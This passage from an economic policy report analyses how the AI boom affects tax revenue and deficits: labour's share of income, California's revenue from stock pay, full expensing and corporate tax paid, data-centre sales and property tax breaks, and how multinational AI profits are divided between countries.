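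Dynan and colleagues assume a smaller boost to growth, but one that lasts for 30 years. Their figure of 39% of GDP is the effect on debt, which adds up the effects on every year's deficit, so it looks far larger than a change in one year's deficit. Spread evenly over the 30 years, it is about 1.3% of GDP a year.

Assumptions about spending matter at least as much. Dynan and colleagues let many programmes shrink relative to the economy, while the AI-specific effects in Harris and colleagues' model mostly raise spending. Neither approach is a forecast of what Congress would do with a larger budget.

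Growth alone doesn't balance the budget in any of the models. An essay in Reason (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a repeat of the 1995–2005 technology boom, when productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster than its long-run trend.

### Whether labour's share will fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks the worry about profits replacing wages is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* argues that displaced workers will move into new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% within a single year for tax revenue to fall. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Over the past 73 years, it has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage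 points a year.

ITIF's arithmetic is right, but its test is too easy to pass. Its method implies that GDP grows by about 4.5% a year, including inflation, so after ten years GDP is about 55% larger. If revenue stayed at its starting level of $4.7 trillion, it would fall from 17% of GDP to 11%. Long before then, the government would have to borrow far more or cut services severely.

ITIF also counts no tax on the income that moves to capital, an assumption that works against its own case. A fairer test compares the tax the Treasury loses on wages with the tax it gains on profits. Suppose labour's share falls by five points in an economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, which moves $1.5 trillion from wages to profits. The table applies Dynan and colleagues' 15% rate to the profits.

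| Tax rate on the lost wages | Tax lost on wages | Tax gained on profits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (ITIF's average for labour income) | $255 billion | $225 billion | $30 billion |
| 25.9% (average for the richest fifth) | $389 billion | $225 billion | $164 billion |
| 35% (the employee in the first example) | $525 billion | $225 billion | $300 billion |

The tax loss is between 0.1% and 1% of GDP, depending heavily on which workers lose their wages. If AI mostly replaces low-paid work, the Treasury loses little tax, though it may pay more in benefits. The loss is much larger if AI replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers.

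The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. ITIF describes labour's share as stable because it has mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s. But the share was at the bottom of that range, 57%, in 2023, and a fall of 0.1 points a year adds up to about seven points over 73 years. AI may also differ from earlier machines, which took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others.

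ITIF is probably right that federal revenue won't fall in dollars. Revenue also rises in Iselin and Nunn's rapid scenario, despite the shift towards profits. But the deficit depends on whether revenue keeps up with spending, which ITIF's test doesn't cover.

### What California has already collected

California taxes high incomes heavily, and its richest 1% pay nearly half of its income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Much of this money comes from shares. Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, which count as wages when the employee receives them, so the company withholds income tax at that point. If the shares then rise in value and the employee sells them, the employee also owes tax on the gain.

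*California Economy and Taxes* (2026), from the state legislature's budget advisers, the Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that California now collects about $14 billion a year in income tax withheld from stock pay at ten large technology companies. That is about 13% of all the income tax that employers withhold, and it accounts for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding in 2026. The office put the proportion at 6% in November 2023, and CalMatters (2026) put it at about 10% for 2025.

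Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how slowly wealth can generate tax revenue. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Tax on the full amount at California's top rate of 13.3% would be about $31 billion, but the listing brought in about $1 billion in tax in November.

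The difference has several causes. Some companies design share awards so that employees owe tax only when the company goes public, which produces one large tax payment. Under the newer "single-trigger" awards, employees owe tax as they earn the shares over several years, often at much lower valuations. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, adds that employees of private companies have been able to sell some shares early in company-organised sales, and that rich shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them. California will collect more tax as Anthropic's staff receive and sell shares, but the amount depends on the share price at the time.

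Revenue from capital gains is even less stable than share prices. If an investor bought a share for $60 and it now trades at $100, selling it would produce a taxable gain of $40. A 20% fall in the price, to $80, would halve that gain, and a 40% fall, to $60, would leave no gain to tax.

The state's forecasts reflect this instability. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office raised its three-year revenue forecast by $25 billion, almost entirely because of AI and the stock market, and warned that the surge probably wouldn't last. Sisney (2026), in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*, calculates that if tax receipts kept beating the June budget at the same pace, they would be about $30 billion ahead by mid-2028. The Office expects them to be only about $11 billion ahead. In the week before Sisney published this, the S&P 500 fell by almost 9% and then regained about half the loss.

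California's Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the AI boom looks like a speculative bubble, so it deliberately forecasts less revenue than recent receipts suggest. Its report *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) projects a $2 billion deficit for that year, the state's fifth annual deficit in a row. If share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027, yearly deficits would exceed $30 billion. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that they could reach $35 billion by 2028–29. The state's reserves and borrowing capacity wouldn't cover that, so it would almost certainly have to cut services or raise taxes within a couple of years.

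Bove reports that the internet boom of the 1990s raised yearly federal revenue by about 2.2% of GDP, mostly through capital gains taxes, and that the improvement disappeared within a decade. That increase is far larger than the 0.14% of GDP that Dynan and colleagues expect from higher productivity alone. A stock-market boom can therefore make the public finances look much healthier than the underlying growth justifies.

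Property taxes on data centres are a steadier source of revenue because they don't depend on share prices. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because of its data centres.

### Proposals for a different tax base

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think governments should prepare to tax spending more and wages less. Their paper *Public Finance in the Age of AI* shows that the most a government can raise from taxing wages falls towards zero as labour's share of income does. For example, if a government can take at most half of wages before people work much less, it can raise up to 30% of GDP when wages are 60% of GDP, but only 5% when wages are 10%.

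A consumption tax, such as a sales tax or value-added tax, applies to spending whether the money came from work or from shares. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who has $100 can buy $80 of goods and pay $20 in tax, which is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages and a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth.

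The tax also doesn't penalise saving. Someone who earns $100, saves it for a year at 5% and then spends the $105 can buy $84 of goods. With a 20% wage tax instead, the same person saves $80 and also ends up with $84.

A consumption tax would raise revenue from some of the gains that income tax misses. A shareholder who buys a yacht by borrowing against shares that have risen in value owes no income tax on the gain, but would pay consumption tax on the yacht.

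Korinek and Lockwood judge proposed AI taxes by the same principle. They accept a tax on the tokens a consumer chatbot produces, because it falls on a final purchase. They oppose taxes on computing power or robots while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because these would discourage investment in equipment that raises productivity. A token tax on businesses would also add to costs at every stage of production. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and AI companies would benefit if governments rejected taxes on computing. Korinek and Lockwood state that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

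They also favour heavier taxes on economic rents, which are profits beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. A company with a unique dataset or a near-monopoly would presumably still operate if the government took a large part of these profits. But rents are hard to distinguish from a fair reward for risk, since a successful AI company's high profits may partly compensate investors for the chance that it would fail.

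Korinek and Lockwood also consider a distant scenario in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little in wages or human consumption to tax. In their simple model, the best response is a yearly tax of around 4% on the AI systems' capital, which matches how much more people value money now than money a year later.

The usual objection to consumption taxes is that poor households spend more of their income than rich ones, so they pay a larger share of it in tax. Korinek and Lockwood reply that the government can spend the revenue on benefits, or tax each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with the amount. But revenue would still be delayed, because an AI billionaire who reinvests everything pays nothing until the money is spent, which could take decades.

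Other proposals would tax capital more directly. Dynan and colleagues cite Zachary Liscow, who wants higher top rates of income and corporate tax and an end to the rule that exempts capital gains from tax when the owner dies. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman supported a Californian proposal to take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years. The think tank ITEP (2026) lists stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations among its options for Congress. ITIF argues that such taxes would reduce investment in AI and research, and Dynan and colleagues agree that they would slow growth somewhat, especially if capital could move to countries with lower taxes.

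A government could also own part of the companies. Dynan and colleagues discuss a public fund that buys shares and receives the same returns as other shareholders. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits but have no reason to reduce what their owners receive, so a public stake might bring in more than a tax at a similar rate. But if the government borrowed to buy the shares, taxpayers would bear the loss in a crash.

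The Tax Foundation, a think tank, warns against designing taxes for the most extreme AI scenarios and prefers reforms that make sense in any scenario. By that standard, taxing capital gains at death has a stronger case than replacing most wage taxes, because those gains escape income tax whether or not AI changes labour's share of income. A large shift towards consumption taxes makes more sense if that share starts to fall quickly.

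## How write-offs and exemptions reduce the tax collected

The big AI builders report record profits in the United States, but the federal government currently collects far less than 21% of those profits in tax. One reason is that companies can deduct the cost of servers immediately, which mostly postpones the tax. Many states also exempt servers from sales tax, which permanently reduces the revenue they collect.

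### The 2025 tax law

Companies pay tax on their income minus their costs. They deduct wages and electricity as they pay them, but they traditionally had to spread the price of a machine over several years. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored full expensing for most equipment bought after 19 January that year, so a company can deduct the whole price in the year it puts the equipment into use.

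For a $100 server, full expensing cuts tax by $21 in the first year. On the ordinary five-year schedule for computers, the company would deduct $20 that year and save $4.20. (The schedule starts halfway through the first year, so it runs into a sixth.)

| Year | Tax saved with full expensing | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $4.20 |
| 2 | 0 | $6.72 |
| 3 | 0 | $4.03 |
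| 4 | 0 | $2.42 |
| 5 | 0 | $2.42 |
| 6 | 0 | $1.21 |
| Total | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Value in year 1, at 6% interest | $21.00 | $18.98 |

The company saves $21 either way. Getting it all at once is worth about $2 more, or 2% of the server's price. The 2025 law added less than that, because under the previous rules companies could have deducted 40% of the price at once in 2025 and 20% in 2026.

Owners deduct the cost of data-centre buildings over 39 years instead of immediately, so $100 of building saves about 54 cents of tax a year. At 6% interest, those savings are worth about $8.50 today. Land cannot be depreciated. In the earlier example of a rack that costs $4.5 million including its share of the data centre, the $3 million of servers qualifies for full expensing. Some of the $0.9 million of electrical and cooling systems may also qualify if they support the servers rather than the building,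 so owners have good reason to separate these costs from building costs.

The law also let companies once again immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. Since 2022 they had been spreading research costs over five years, with only a tenth deductible in the first year. Under that rule, an AI lab with $100 of sales and $100 of research salaries made no profit but had taxable income of $90 in the first year. The law also let companies deduct any research costs from 2022–2024 that they had not yet deducted, either in 2025 or over 2025 and 2026.

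Companies can deduct interest up to a limit, which the 2025 law loosened. The limit is now 30% of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, whereas from 2022 to 2024 companies had to subtract depreciation first. A data-centre company with earnings of $100 before subtracting $60 of depreciation can now deduct up to $30 of interest, compared with $12 before. The change matters most to heavy borrowers such as CoreWeave. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion of interest on its debt in its last financial year, which is far below its limit.

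A deduction reduces a company's tax only when it has profits to set it against. If a $3 million rack earns $1.8 million in its first year, full expensing produces a tax loss of $1.2 million. Google can set that loss against its advertising profits straight away. A new cloud company with no other income has to carry the loss forward, and the loss can then offset at most 80% of each year's taxable income.

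### How growing spending keeps postponing tax

A company that buys one server postpones tax for a few years and then pays it. If it buys more servers each year than the year before, its new deductions exceed the ones it has already used up on earlier servers. The table compares tax under full expensing with tax on the ordinary schedule for a company that increases its spending, holds it steady and then stops.

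| Year | Spending on servers | Tax compared with the ordinary schedule | Total tax postponed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | −$17 | $17 |
| 2 | $200 | −$27 | $44 |
| 3 | $300 | −$33 | $77 |
| 4 | $300 | −$20 | $96 |
| 5 | $300 | −$11 | $107 |
| 6 | 0 | +$46 | $62 |
| 7–10 | 0 | +$62 | 0 |

Tax receipts start to recover in the fourth year, as soon as spending stops growing. If the company kept spending $300 a year, its yearly tax would soon match the ordinary schedule, but about $113 of postponed tax would remain unpaid, interest-free, for as long as it kept replacing its servers.

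If the company is still profitable when spending stops in year six, the tax comes due quickly. If it stopped buying because its customers had disappeared, there may be little profit to tax, and the government would have borne 21% of the cost of servers that never paid off. Under the ordinary schedule, the government would have borne the same share more slowly, as long as the company had other profits to deduct the cost from.

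### What the largest builders paid

The table compares federal income tax paid in cash with profits earned in the United States. The figures come from the *Income Taxes* notes in the 2025 annual reports of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and from Microsoft's equivalent note for the year to June 2026.

| Company | US profit before tax | Federal income tax paid | Tax as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
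| Amazon | $89.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 3.1% |
| Alphabet | $143.6 billion | $13.7 billion | 9.5% |
| Meta | $79.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 5.2% |
| Microsoft | $103.6 billion | $6.2 billion | 6.0% |
| Total | $416.4 billion | $26.8 billion | 6.4% |

In 2024 Amazon had paid 12.3% and Alphabet 18.4%. At the full 21% rate, the four companies would have paid about $87 billion, or $61 billion more than they did.

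Published rates vary because some use a company's cash payments in a given year, which include instalments and refunds that belong to other years. Gardner (2026), in *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate*, instead uses the $2.5 billion in tax that Microsoft calculated on the year's profits. Company accounts show much higher rates than either method because they count postponed tax as a cost immediately. Amazon reported a worldwide tax charge of $19.1 billion for 2025, or 19.6% of its profit, but paid $8.3 billion.

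Balance sheets show how much of the tax is merely late. The tax that Microsoft had postponed through depreciation rose from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion in a year, and the other three companies' total rose by about $15 billion. Together that is $27 billion, or a little under half of the $61 billion gap. (The figures include some state and foreign tax.)

Other deductions and credits account for much of the rest. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, add up what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla reported saving in 2025:

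- Faster depreciation: $15.3 billion
- Deductions for earlier years' research: $13.8 billion
- Deductions for employees' shares: $9.7 billion
- Research tax credits: $8.8 billion
- A lower rate on some income from foreign customers: $4.5 billion

The one-off deduction for earlier research will stop lowering these companies' tax once they have used it up. Calling the share deduction a tax break is a little misleading, because employees generally owe income tax on the value of the shares, often at a higher rate than the 21% the company saves by deducting it.

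Some reported profit isn't taxable yet, because companies often have to report gains on start-up shares they haven't sold. Alphabet's postponed tax on investment gains rose by $5.3 billion in 2025, which corresponds to about $25 billion of gains at a 21% tax rate. The low tax rates in the table therefore reflect both the AI boom in share values and the purchase of servers.

### The 15% minimum tax

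In 2022 Congress created the corporate alternative minimum tax, which is supposed to make companies with average profits above $1 billion pay at least 15% of the profit they report to shareholders. It does little to limit the tax savings from full expensing, because companies can use the depreciation from their tax returns when they calculate their profit for the minimum tax.

Take a company that earns $200 before depreciation and buys $100 of servers, which it spreads over five years in its accounts.

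- Its reported profit is $200 − $20 = $180, and 15% of that is $27.
- Its profit under the minimum tax's own rules is $200 − $100 = $100, and 15% of that is $15.
- Its ordinary tax is 21% of $100, or $21.

The company pays $21 and the minimum tax adds nothing. If the minimum tax applied to the reported profit, the company would owe another $6. Richard Rubin of the *Wall Street Journal* notes that the minimum tax was written to preserve incentives for capital investment, and that Amazon's filings show little sign of the tax.

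Meta has been an exception, because the minimum tax initially gave less protection to research deductions than to depreciation. The company expected to owe the tax from 2025 and recorded a $15.9 billion charge that autumn, mostly for tax benefits it no longer expected to use. The Treasury then changed the calculation, and according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, companies may now subtract their older research costs for the minimum tax on the same timetable as for ordinary tax.

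Meta reversed about half of its charge as a result. Meta (2026) reported an $8.0 billion tax benefit for the first quarter, an accounting gain rather than a refund, which gave it a tax rate of −23%. Wamhoff and Gardner argue that the Treasury's change violates the law it is meant to carry out.

### Federal receipts

Corporate tax receipts have fallen sharply since the 2025 law, even though profits at the largest technology companies have risen. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), receipts were $28 billion, or 26%, lower than a year earlier. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) attributed this to the larger deductions for investment. After nine months the shortfall had grown to $86 billion, or 24%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

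These figures cover every company and every part of the law, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. But the tax that the four builders calculated on their US profits for the year fell by about $34 billion from one annual report to the next. (Alphabet's figure includes state tax.) The companies' financial years don't match the government's, so the two falls aren't directly comparable, but the four companies probably account for a substantial part of the national decline.

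Total federal receipts still rose by $142 billion over the nine months, as income and payroll taxes increased and customs duties brought in an extra $55 billion. Some of the increase in income tax presumably came from the same boom, through technology workers' pay and shares.

### The arguments over full expensing

Economists who favour full expensing argue that it removes a tax on investment. In a Tax Foundation article, *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu points out that companies have always been able to deduct wages in full, while deductions for equipment lost part of their value because they were delayed. On this view, the 2025 law gave servers the same tax treatment as wages but left buildings at a disadvantage.

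Full expensing works as if the government had bought a 21% share in each server. Suppose a company buys a server for $100, and it brings in $106 a year later and is then worthless. If investors could have earned 6% elsewhere, the investment just breaks even.

- The government gives up $21 of tax now and collects 21% of $106, or $22.26, next year.
- At 6% interest, $21 now is worth exactly $22.26 next year, so the government gains nothing and the investment bears no tax.
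- If the server brings in $130 instead, the government collects $27.30. That is $5.04 more than it needs to recover its $21 with interest.

That $5.04 is 21% of the extra $24, so the tax falls only on profits above the normal return. This is close to the tax on economic rents that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. It could raise a lot of money if a few AI companies became extremely profitable.

This result no longer holds when the company borrows, because it deducts both the server and the interest on the loan that paid for it. In the break-even case, the company needs to borrow only $79 after its $21 tax saving. Deducting the $4.74 of interest saves it another $1, so an investment that earned nothing before tax earns $1 after tax at the government's expense. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) notes that even many supporters of expensing see a risk of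 tax shelters when companies can combine it with nearly unlimited interest deductions.

Wamhoff and colleagues also argue that expensing favours machines over people. In their example, a company that spends $500,000 on a machine over ten years, perhaps with a loan, can deduct the full amount in the first year, while a company that pays a worker the same amount over ten years must spread the deductions over that period. But the second company deducts wages as it pays them, just as a company that buys a machine with cash deducts the price when it pays. The machine's advantage comes from deducting the interest on the loan as well as the price. Payroll taxes are a more straightforward bias towards machines, because they apply only to workers.

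A simpler objection is that the tax break pays companies for servers they would have bought anyway. This seems persuasive for the current boom, because full expensing is worth about 2% of a server's price, and companies have kept ordering while computer prices rose by more than that in a single quarter. When chips are scarce, chipmakers may also capture part of the benefit by raising prices. The case for expensing is stronger for ordinary businesses with thin profit margins, which are more likely to drop an investment over a small difference in cost.

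Some members of Congress want to exclude data centres from certain tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would bar AI data centres from immediate write-offs, although Wamhoff and colleagues describe it as tying the largest write-offs to a site's environmental and energy-efficient design. Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026) describes a House bill that would deny data centres full expensing and the tax benefits of Opportunity Zones, a programme for investment in poorer areas.

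For each $100 server, bills like these would bring the Treasury $16.80 more in the first year but less in each of the following five, so the lasting gain would be worth about $2. Limiting interest deductions on equipment that a company has already written off would address the subsidy for borrowing more directly.

### State sales-tax exemptions

State sales-tax exemptions are simpler than federal full expensing and can be worth more. In a state with a 6% sales tax, exempting a $100 server permanently saves the buyer $6. The buyer gives up the federal deduction for that sales tax, which reduces the exemption's value to $4.74, still more than twice the value of full expensing.

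The owner gets the saving again each time it replaces the server. In the earlier example of a 1,000-rack data centre, replacing the racks every six years costs $500 million a year, so a 6% exemption costs the state $30 million a year. Replacing them every three years raises the state's cost to $60 million a year. *Wisconsin Data Center Tax Break Will Cost Taxpayers More Than $2 Billion* (Kertscher, 2026) reports that Wisconsin expects to lose $1.5 billion while companies build its large data centres and another $369 million every year after that.

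Forty states now subsidise data centres in some way, most often through sales tax, according to CBPP, a Washington think tank. Their early estimates of the cost were often far too low:

| State | Earlier estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million for 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion |

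The Virginia and Texas figures come from Bloomberg Tax. The Georgia figures come from AutoInformed, a trade site that summarises a report by the watchdog Good Jobs First. Most of these exemptions have no fixed budget, so their cost rises with the price and number of servers. States that based their forecasts on conventional data centres weren't prepared for AI racks costing $3 million each.

In April 2025, Good Jobs First estimated that ten states were losing about $3.1 billion a year to data-centre tax breaks, according to Bloomberg's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The latest figures for Virginia, Texas and Georgia alone add up to over $5 billion. The national total is higher still, since 14 states don't disclose what their exemptions cost, according to News From The States. Illinois stopped publishing its yearly figure in fiscal 2023, after the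 number of exempt projects had started to climb (Fortune, 2026).

Supporters reply that a sales tax should fall on consumers rather than on business equipment. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, defends the exemptions as sound policy rather than subsidies. If a state taxes a server and then taxes the services that depend on it, customers pay tax on top of tax. This is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for exempting only large data centres. Virginia's exemption requires a minimum investment and a minimum number of jobs, so a small firm buying a few office computers doesn't qualify.

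### Whether exemptions change where companies build

An exemption can pay for itself only if it attracts data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Suppose the exemption costs the state $30 million a year in sales tax for each data centre. The table shows how much other tax each one must bring in for the state to break even.

| Share of data centres that came because of the exemption | Other tax needed from each data centre per year |
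|---|---|
| 90% | $3.3 million |
| 50% | $30 million |
| 20% | $120 million |

The usual argument for Virginia's exemption is that it attracts investment that would otherwise go elsewhere. The state legislature's audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That was before the AI boom, when companies had more choice of sites with enough electricity. A tax saving of several per cent can still sway a company choosing between two similar sites on either side of a state border, but it matters less when only one of them can get power within a reasonable time.

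An exemption may help one state win data centres from its neighbours, but when forty states offer subsidies, much of that advantage disappears and the companies keep the money. Bloomberg's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that opponents of the tax breaks cite signs that plenty of construction would go ahead without them.

A data centre's jobs bring in little tax once it is open. A 2024 study by Virginia's audit commission found that most of the economic benefit came during construction and that a typical data centre, once open, employed only about 50 people full-time. If each of them earns $100,000 and pays 5% in state income tax, the state collects $250,000 a year. A tax exemption worth $30 million a year would cost the state $600,000 per job each year. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First told Spotlight PA (2026) that the permanent jobs are often in security,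 maintenance or administration, and that many of the workers are employed by local contractors rather than the technology companies.

Several states are reconsidering their exemptions. Virginia's dates from 2010 and runs until 2035, but DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026) reports that both chambers proposed budgets in 2026 that would have ended or severely weakened it. The regular session ended without a budget because of the dispute. Ohio's governor has suspended new exemptions, and Washington's legislature voted to roll back the state's exemption, but Georgia's governor vetoed new limits.

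These changes could eventually provide better evidence than any existing study of whether exemptions attract data centres. If companies keep building in states that withdraw their exemptions, those states did not need to give up most of the tax revenue. But companies choose sites years in advance, so construction in 2026 mostly reflects decisions made under earlier tax rules.

### Property tax

County governments often do better than states because they tax data centres' property. Suppose a county charges 4% a year on the assessed value of equipment, and assesses a server at 50% of its price in the first year, 40% in the second and so on down to 10% in the fifth. Over five years, a $100 server brings in $2.00 + $1.60 + $1.20 + $0.80 + $0.40 = $6, the same amount the state gives up by exempting the server from the state's 6% sales tax. The county also taxes the land and the building.

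Loudoun County gets most of the property tax on its data centres, while taxpayers across Virginia bear the cost of the sales-tax exemption. This helps explain how data centres can benefit the county, which has lowered residents' taxes partly because of them, and still be expensive for the state as a whole. The 2024 audit found that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue in areas with an established industry.

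Other places gain less because some states also exempt data centres from property tax on buildings or equipment, and local governments can lose their share of the sales tax. AutoInformed puts that sales tax loss at $1.1 billion for Georgia's localities in 2026. Assessors may also value data centres too low. Critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of doing this, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

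Property tax on servers is also less reliable than property tax on houses. A data centre with $3 billion of servers whose ages are evenly spread would pay $36 million a year to the county in the example. If the owner stopped replacing the servers, the payment would fall to $24 million after one year and about $14 million after two. A county that has used the money to cut residents' taxes or hire teachers would have to reverse those decisions quickly, even if the data centre was still running.

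## How AI profits are divided between countries

A county can tax the servers inside its borders, but the profit from an AI service has no obvious location. The customers may be in Germany, the servers in Ireland and the researchers in the United States, and each country could reasonably claim a share. Current tax rules assign most of the profit to the company within the group that owns the software and makes the main business decisions, wherever the group has chosen to locate it. Countries that supply only customers or buildings can usually tax only a small, fairly fixed amount of profit.

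### Taxable presence and transfer prices

Most tax treaties follow a model from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under this model, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory, so having customers there isn't enough.

Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Need to Reboot* how these rules apply to AI. They work for KPMG, which advises multinationals, and want to keep the rules largely as they are. A data centre normally counts as a foreign company's permanent establishment only if that company owns or leases the servers, or if its staff regularly work there. Groups therefore tend to set up a separate local company that owns the servers and sells hosting to the rest of the group, so that the foreign company is only buying a service.

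The price of that service is a transfer price, and tax authorities expect it to match what independent companies would have agreed. For data centres, the usual method is to pay the local company its costs plus a margin, taken from the accounts of independent firms that do similar work. Plowgian and colleagues give three reasons why the margin is low:

- The local staff mostly maintain equipment and keep the building secure, while the engineers who design the hardware and software work elsewhere.
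- The local company owns the servers but not the software or patents.
- Executives elsewhere decide how much to build, so they bear the risk that the chips stand idle, and the reward for taking that risk belongs to their company.

The argument about risk matters most because AI data centres are expensive and might not pay off. By the same argument, a local company that owns billions of dollars' worth of servers isn't necessarily entitled to much of the profit from them.

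A country with cheap power or a cold climate might argue that its data centres deserve a higher margin. Plowgian and colleagues reply that landowners would capture much of this advantage by charging higher prices, and that the rest should go to the foreign company because it can choose among many countries. This argument was stronger when sites were plentiful. Where grid connections are hard to get, an independent owner of a connected site could probably charge more than its costs plus a small margin.

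### How 30 of profit becomes 3.7

Suppose a country's customers pay 100 for AI services. A local sales company has costs of 10 and earns a 5% margin on them. A local data-centre company has costs of 40 and earns 8%. The foreign company that owns the software spends 20 on research and keeps whatever is left. (Both margins are invented.)

| Company | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sales company | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
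| Local data-centre company | 43.2 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Foreign owner of the software | 46.3 | 20 | 26.3 |
| Whole group | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The customers' country can tax 3.7 of the 30 in profit. At a rate of 25%, it collects about 0.9, compared with 7.5 if it could tax all the profit. Nearly all of the 0.9 comes from the data centre, so the country would collect only about 0.1 if the servers were in another country.

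The local profit doesn't depend on how well the AI business does, so the host government gets a steady income but no extra revenue when the group's profit rises. If customers paid 130 for the same service, the group's profit would double to 60 and the country would still collect 0.9. If they paid only 60, the group would lose 10 and the country would still collect 0.9, at least until the group closed the data centre.

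AI data centres bring in more tax than ordinary ones because the same margin applies to more expensive equipment. For the $3 million rack in the earlier payback example, running costs and depreciation over six years come to $690,000 a year. An 8% margin on that is about $55,000, and 25% tax on the margin is about $14,000. By comparison, customers would pay $1.98 million a year to use the rack, even in the earlier case with discounts and idle time.

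### Services and royalties

Royalties are an exception to the rule about permanent establishments. Many treaties let a country withhold tax from royalties that its residents pay to foreign companies, even if those companies have no presence there. Some governments therefore argue that payments for AI or cloud services are partly royalties for the use of secret know-how. Australia's tax office has said that it is exploring withholding tax on cloud transactions.

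In the example, the local sales company keeps 10.5 and sends 89.5 abroad. If all of the money sent abroad counted as a royalty, a 5% withholding tax would raise about 4.5, nearly five times what the country collects from the two local companies. A 10% tax would raise about 9, more than the 7.5 from taxing all the profit at 25%. The tax applies to revenue, so a foreign company would owe it even if it made a loss that year.

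The royalty argument looks weak for ordinary customers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model or any knowledge of how it works, so Plowgian and colleagues classify the payment as payment for a service. The argument is stronger when an AI lab gives a cloud company a copy of its model to run. The file of numbers the model learned in training is secret, and a tax authority could call it a secret formula. Plowgian and colleagues acknowledge this risk, especially if the cloud company can also adapt the model for its customers, but reply that the company runs the file without being able to understand it.

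Some proposals would change the definition of taxable presence instead. Lucas de Lima Carvalho, a tax lawyer, has argued that an AI agent working in a country should count as a permanent establishment there. Plowgian and colleagues object that an agent often involves a model developer, an app developer, a cloud company and a customer, and that it is unclear which of them would owe the tax. That is a serious practical problem, but their other objection, that existing transfer prices already reward each country correctly, mostly assumes the point in dispute.

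### How the United States taxes foreign profit and exports

The United States also taxes profits that its companies earn through foreign subsidiaries, but at a reduced rate. The 2025 tax law changed the rules for tax years starting from January 2026. A company now deducts 40% of this profit and pays 21% on the rest, an effective rate of 12.6%. It can subtract 90% of the foreign tax it has paid from its US tax on this profit, so it generally owes no further US tax if its foreign tax rate is at least 14% (12.6% ÷ 0.9).

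The 14% threshold applies to a company's average tax rate across all foreign countries. A company that earns $100 in a country with a 5% tax and $100 in one with a 25% tax pays 15% overall, so it owes the United States nothing on the $100 taxed at 5%.

The US also taxes export profits at a reduced rate. If an American company keeps its software at home and sells AI services to foreign customers, it can deduct a third of the profit from those sales, so it pays about 14% tax on that profit instead of 21%.

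The changes made foreign data centres less attractive for tax purposes. Before 2026, companies could exclude a 10% return on foreign buildings and equipment from the US tax on foreign profit. Equipment in the United States, by contrast, reduced the deduction for exports. The new law ended both rules. Suppose a company owns $100 of servers that earn $30 a year from foreign customers:

| Location of the servers | US tax before 2026 | US tax from 2026 |
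|---|---|---|
| A country with no corporate tax | $2.10 | $3.78 |
| United States | $4.73 | $4.20 |

The foreign location's advantage shrinks from $2.63 to $0.42. Law360's *Treasury Floats Foreign Income Rules After Budget Bill* reports that the Treasury has proposed detailed regulations for the new treatment of foreign subsidiaries, so some of the calculations may still change.

### The global minimum tax

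More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a multinational pays less than 15% in some country, another tax makes up the difference. The agreement has three rules for deciding which country collects that tax, and they apply in the order shown.

| Rule | Country that collects | US-owned groups from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
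| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the group reports the low-taxed profit | Must still pay |
| Income inclusion rule | The parent company's country | Exempt |
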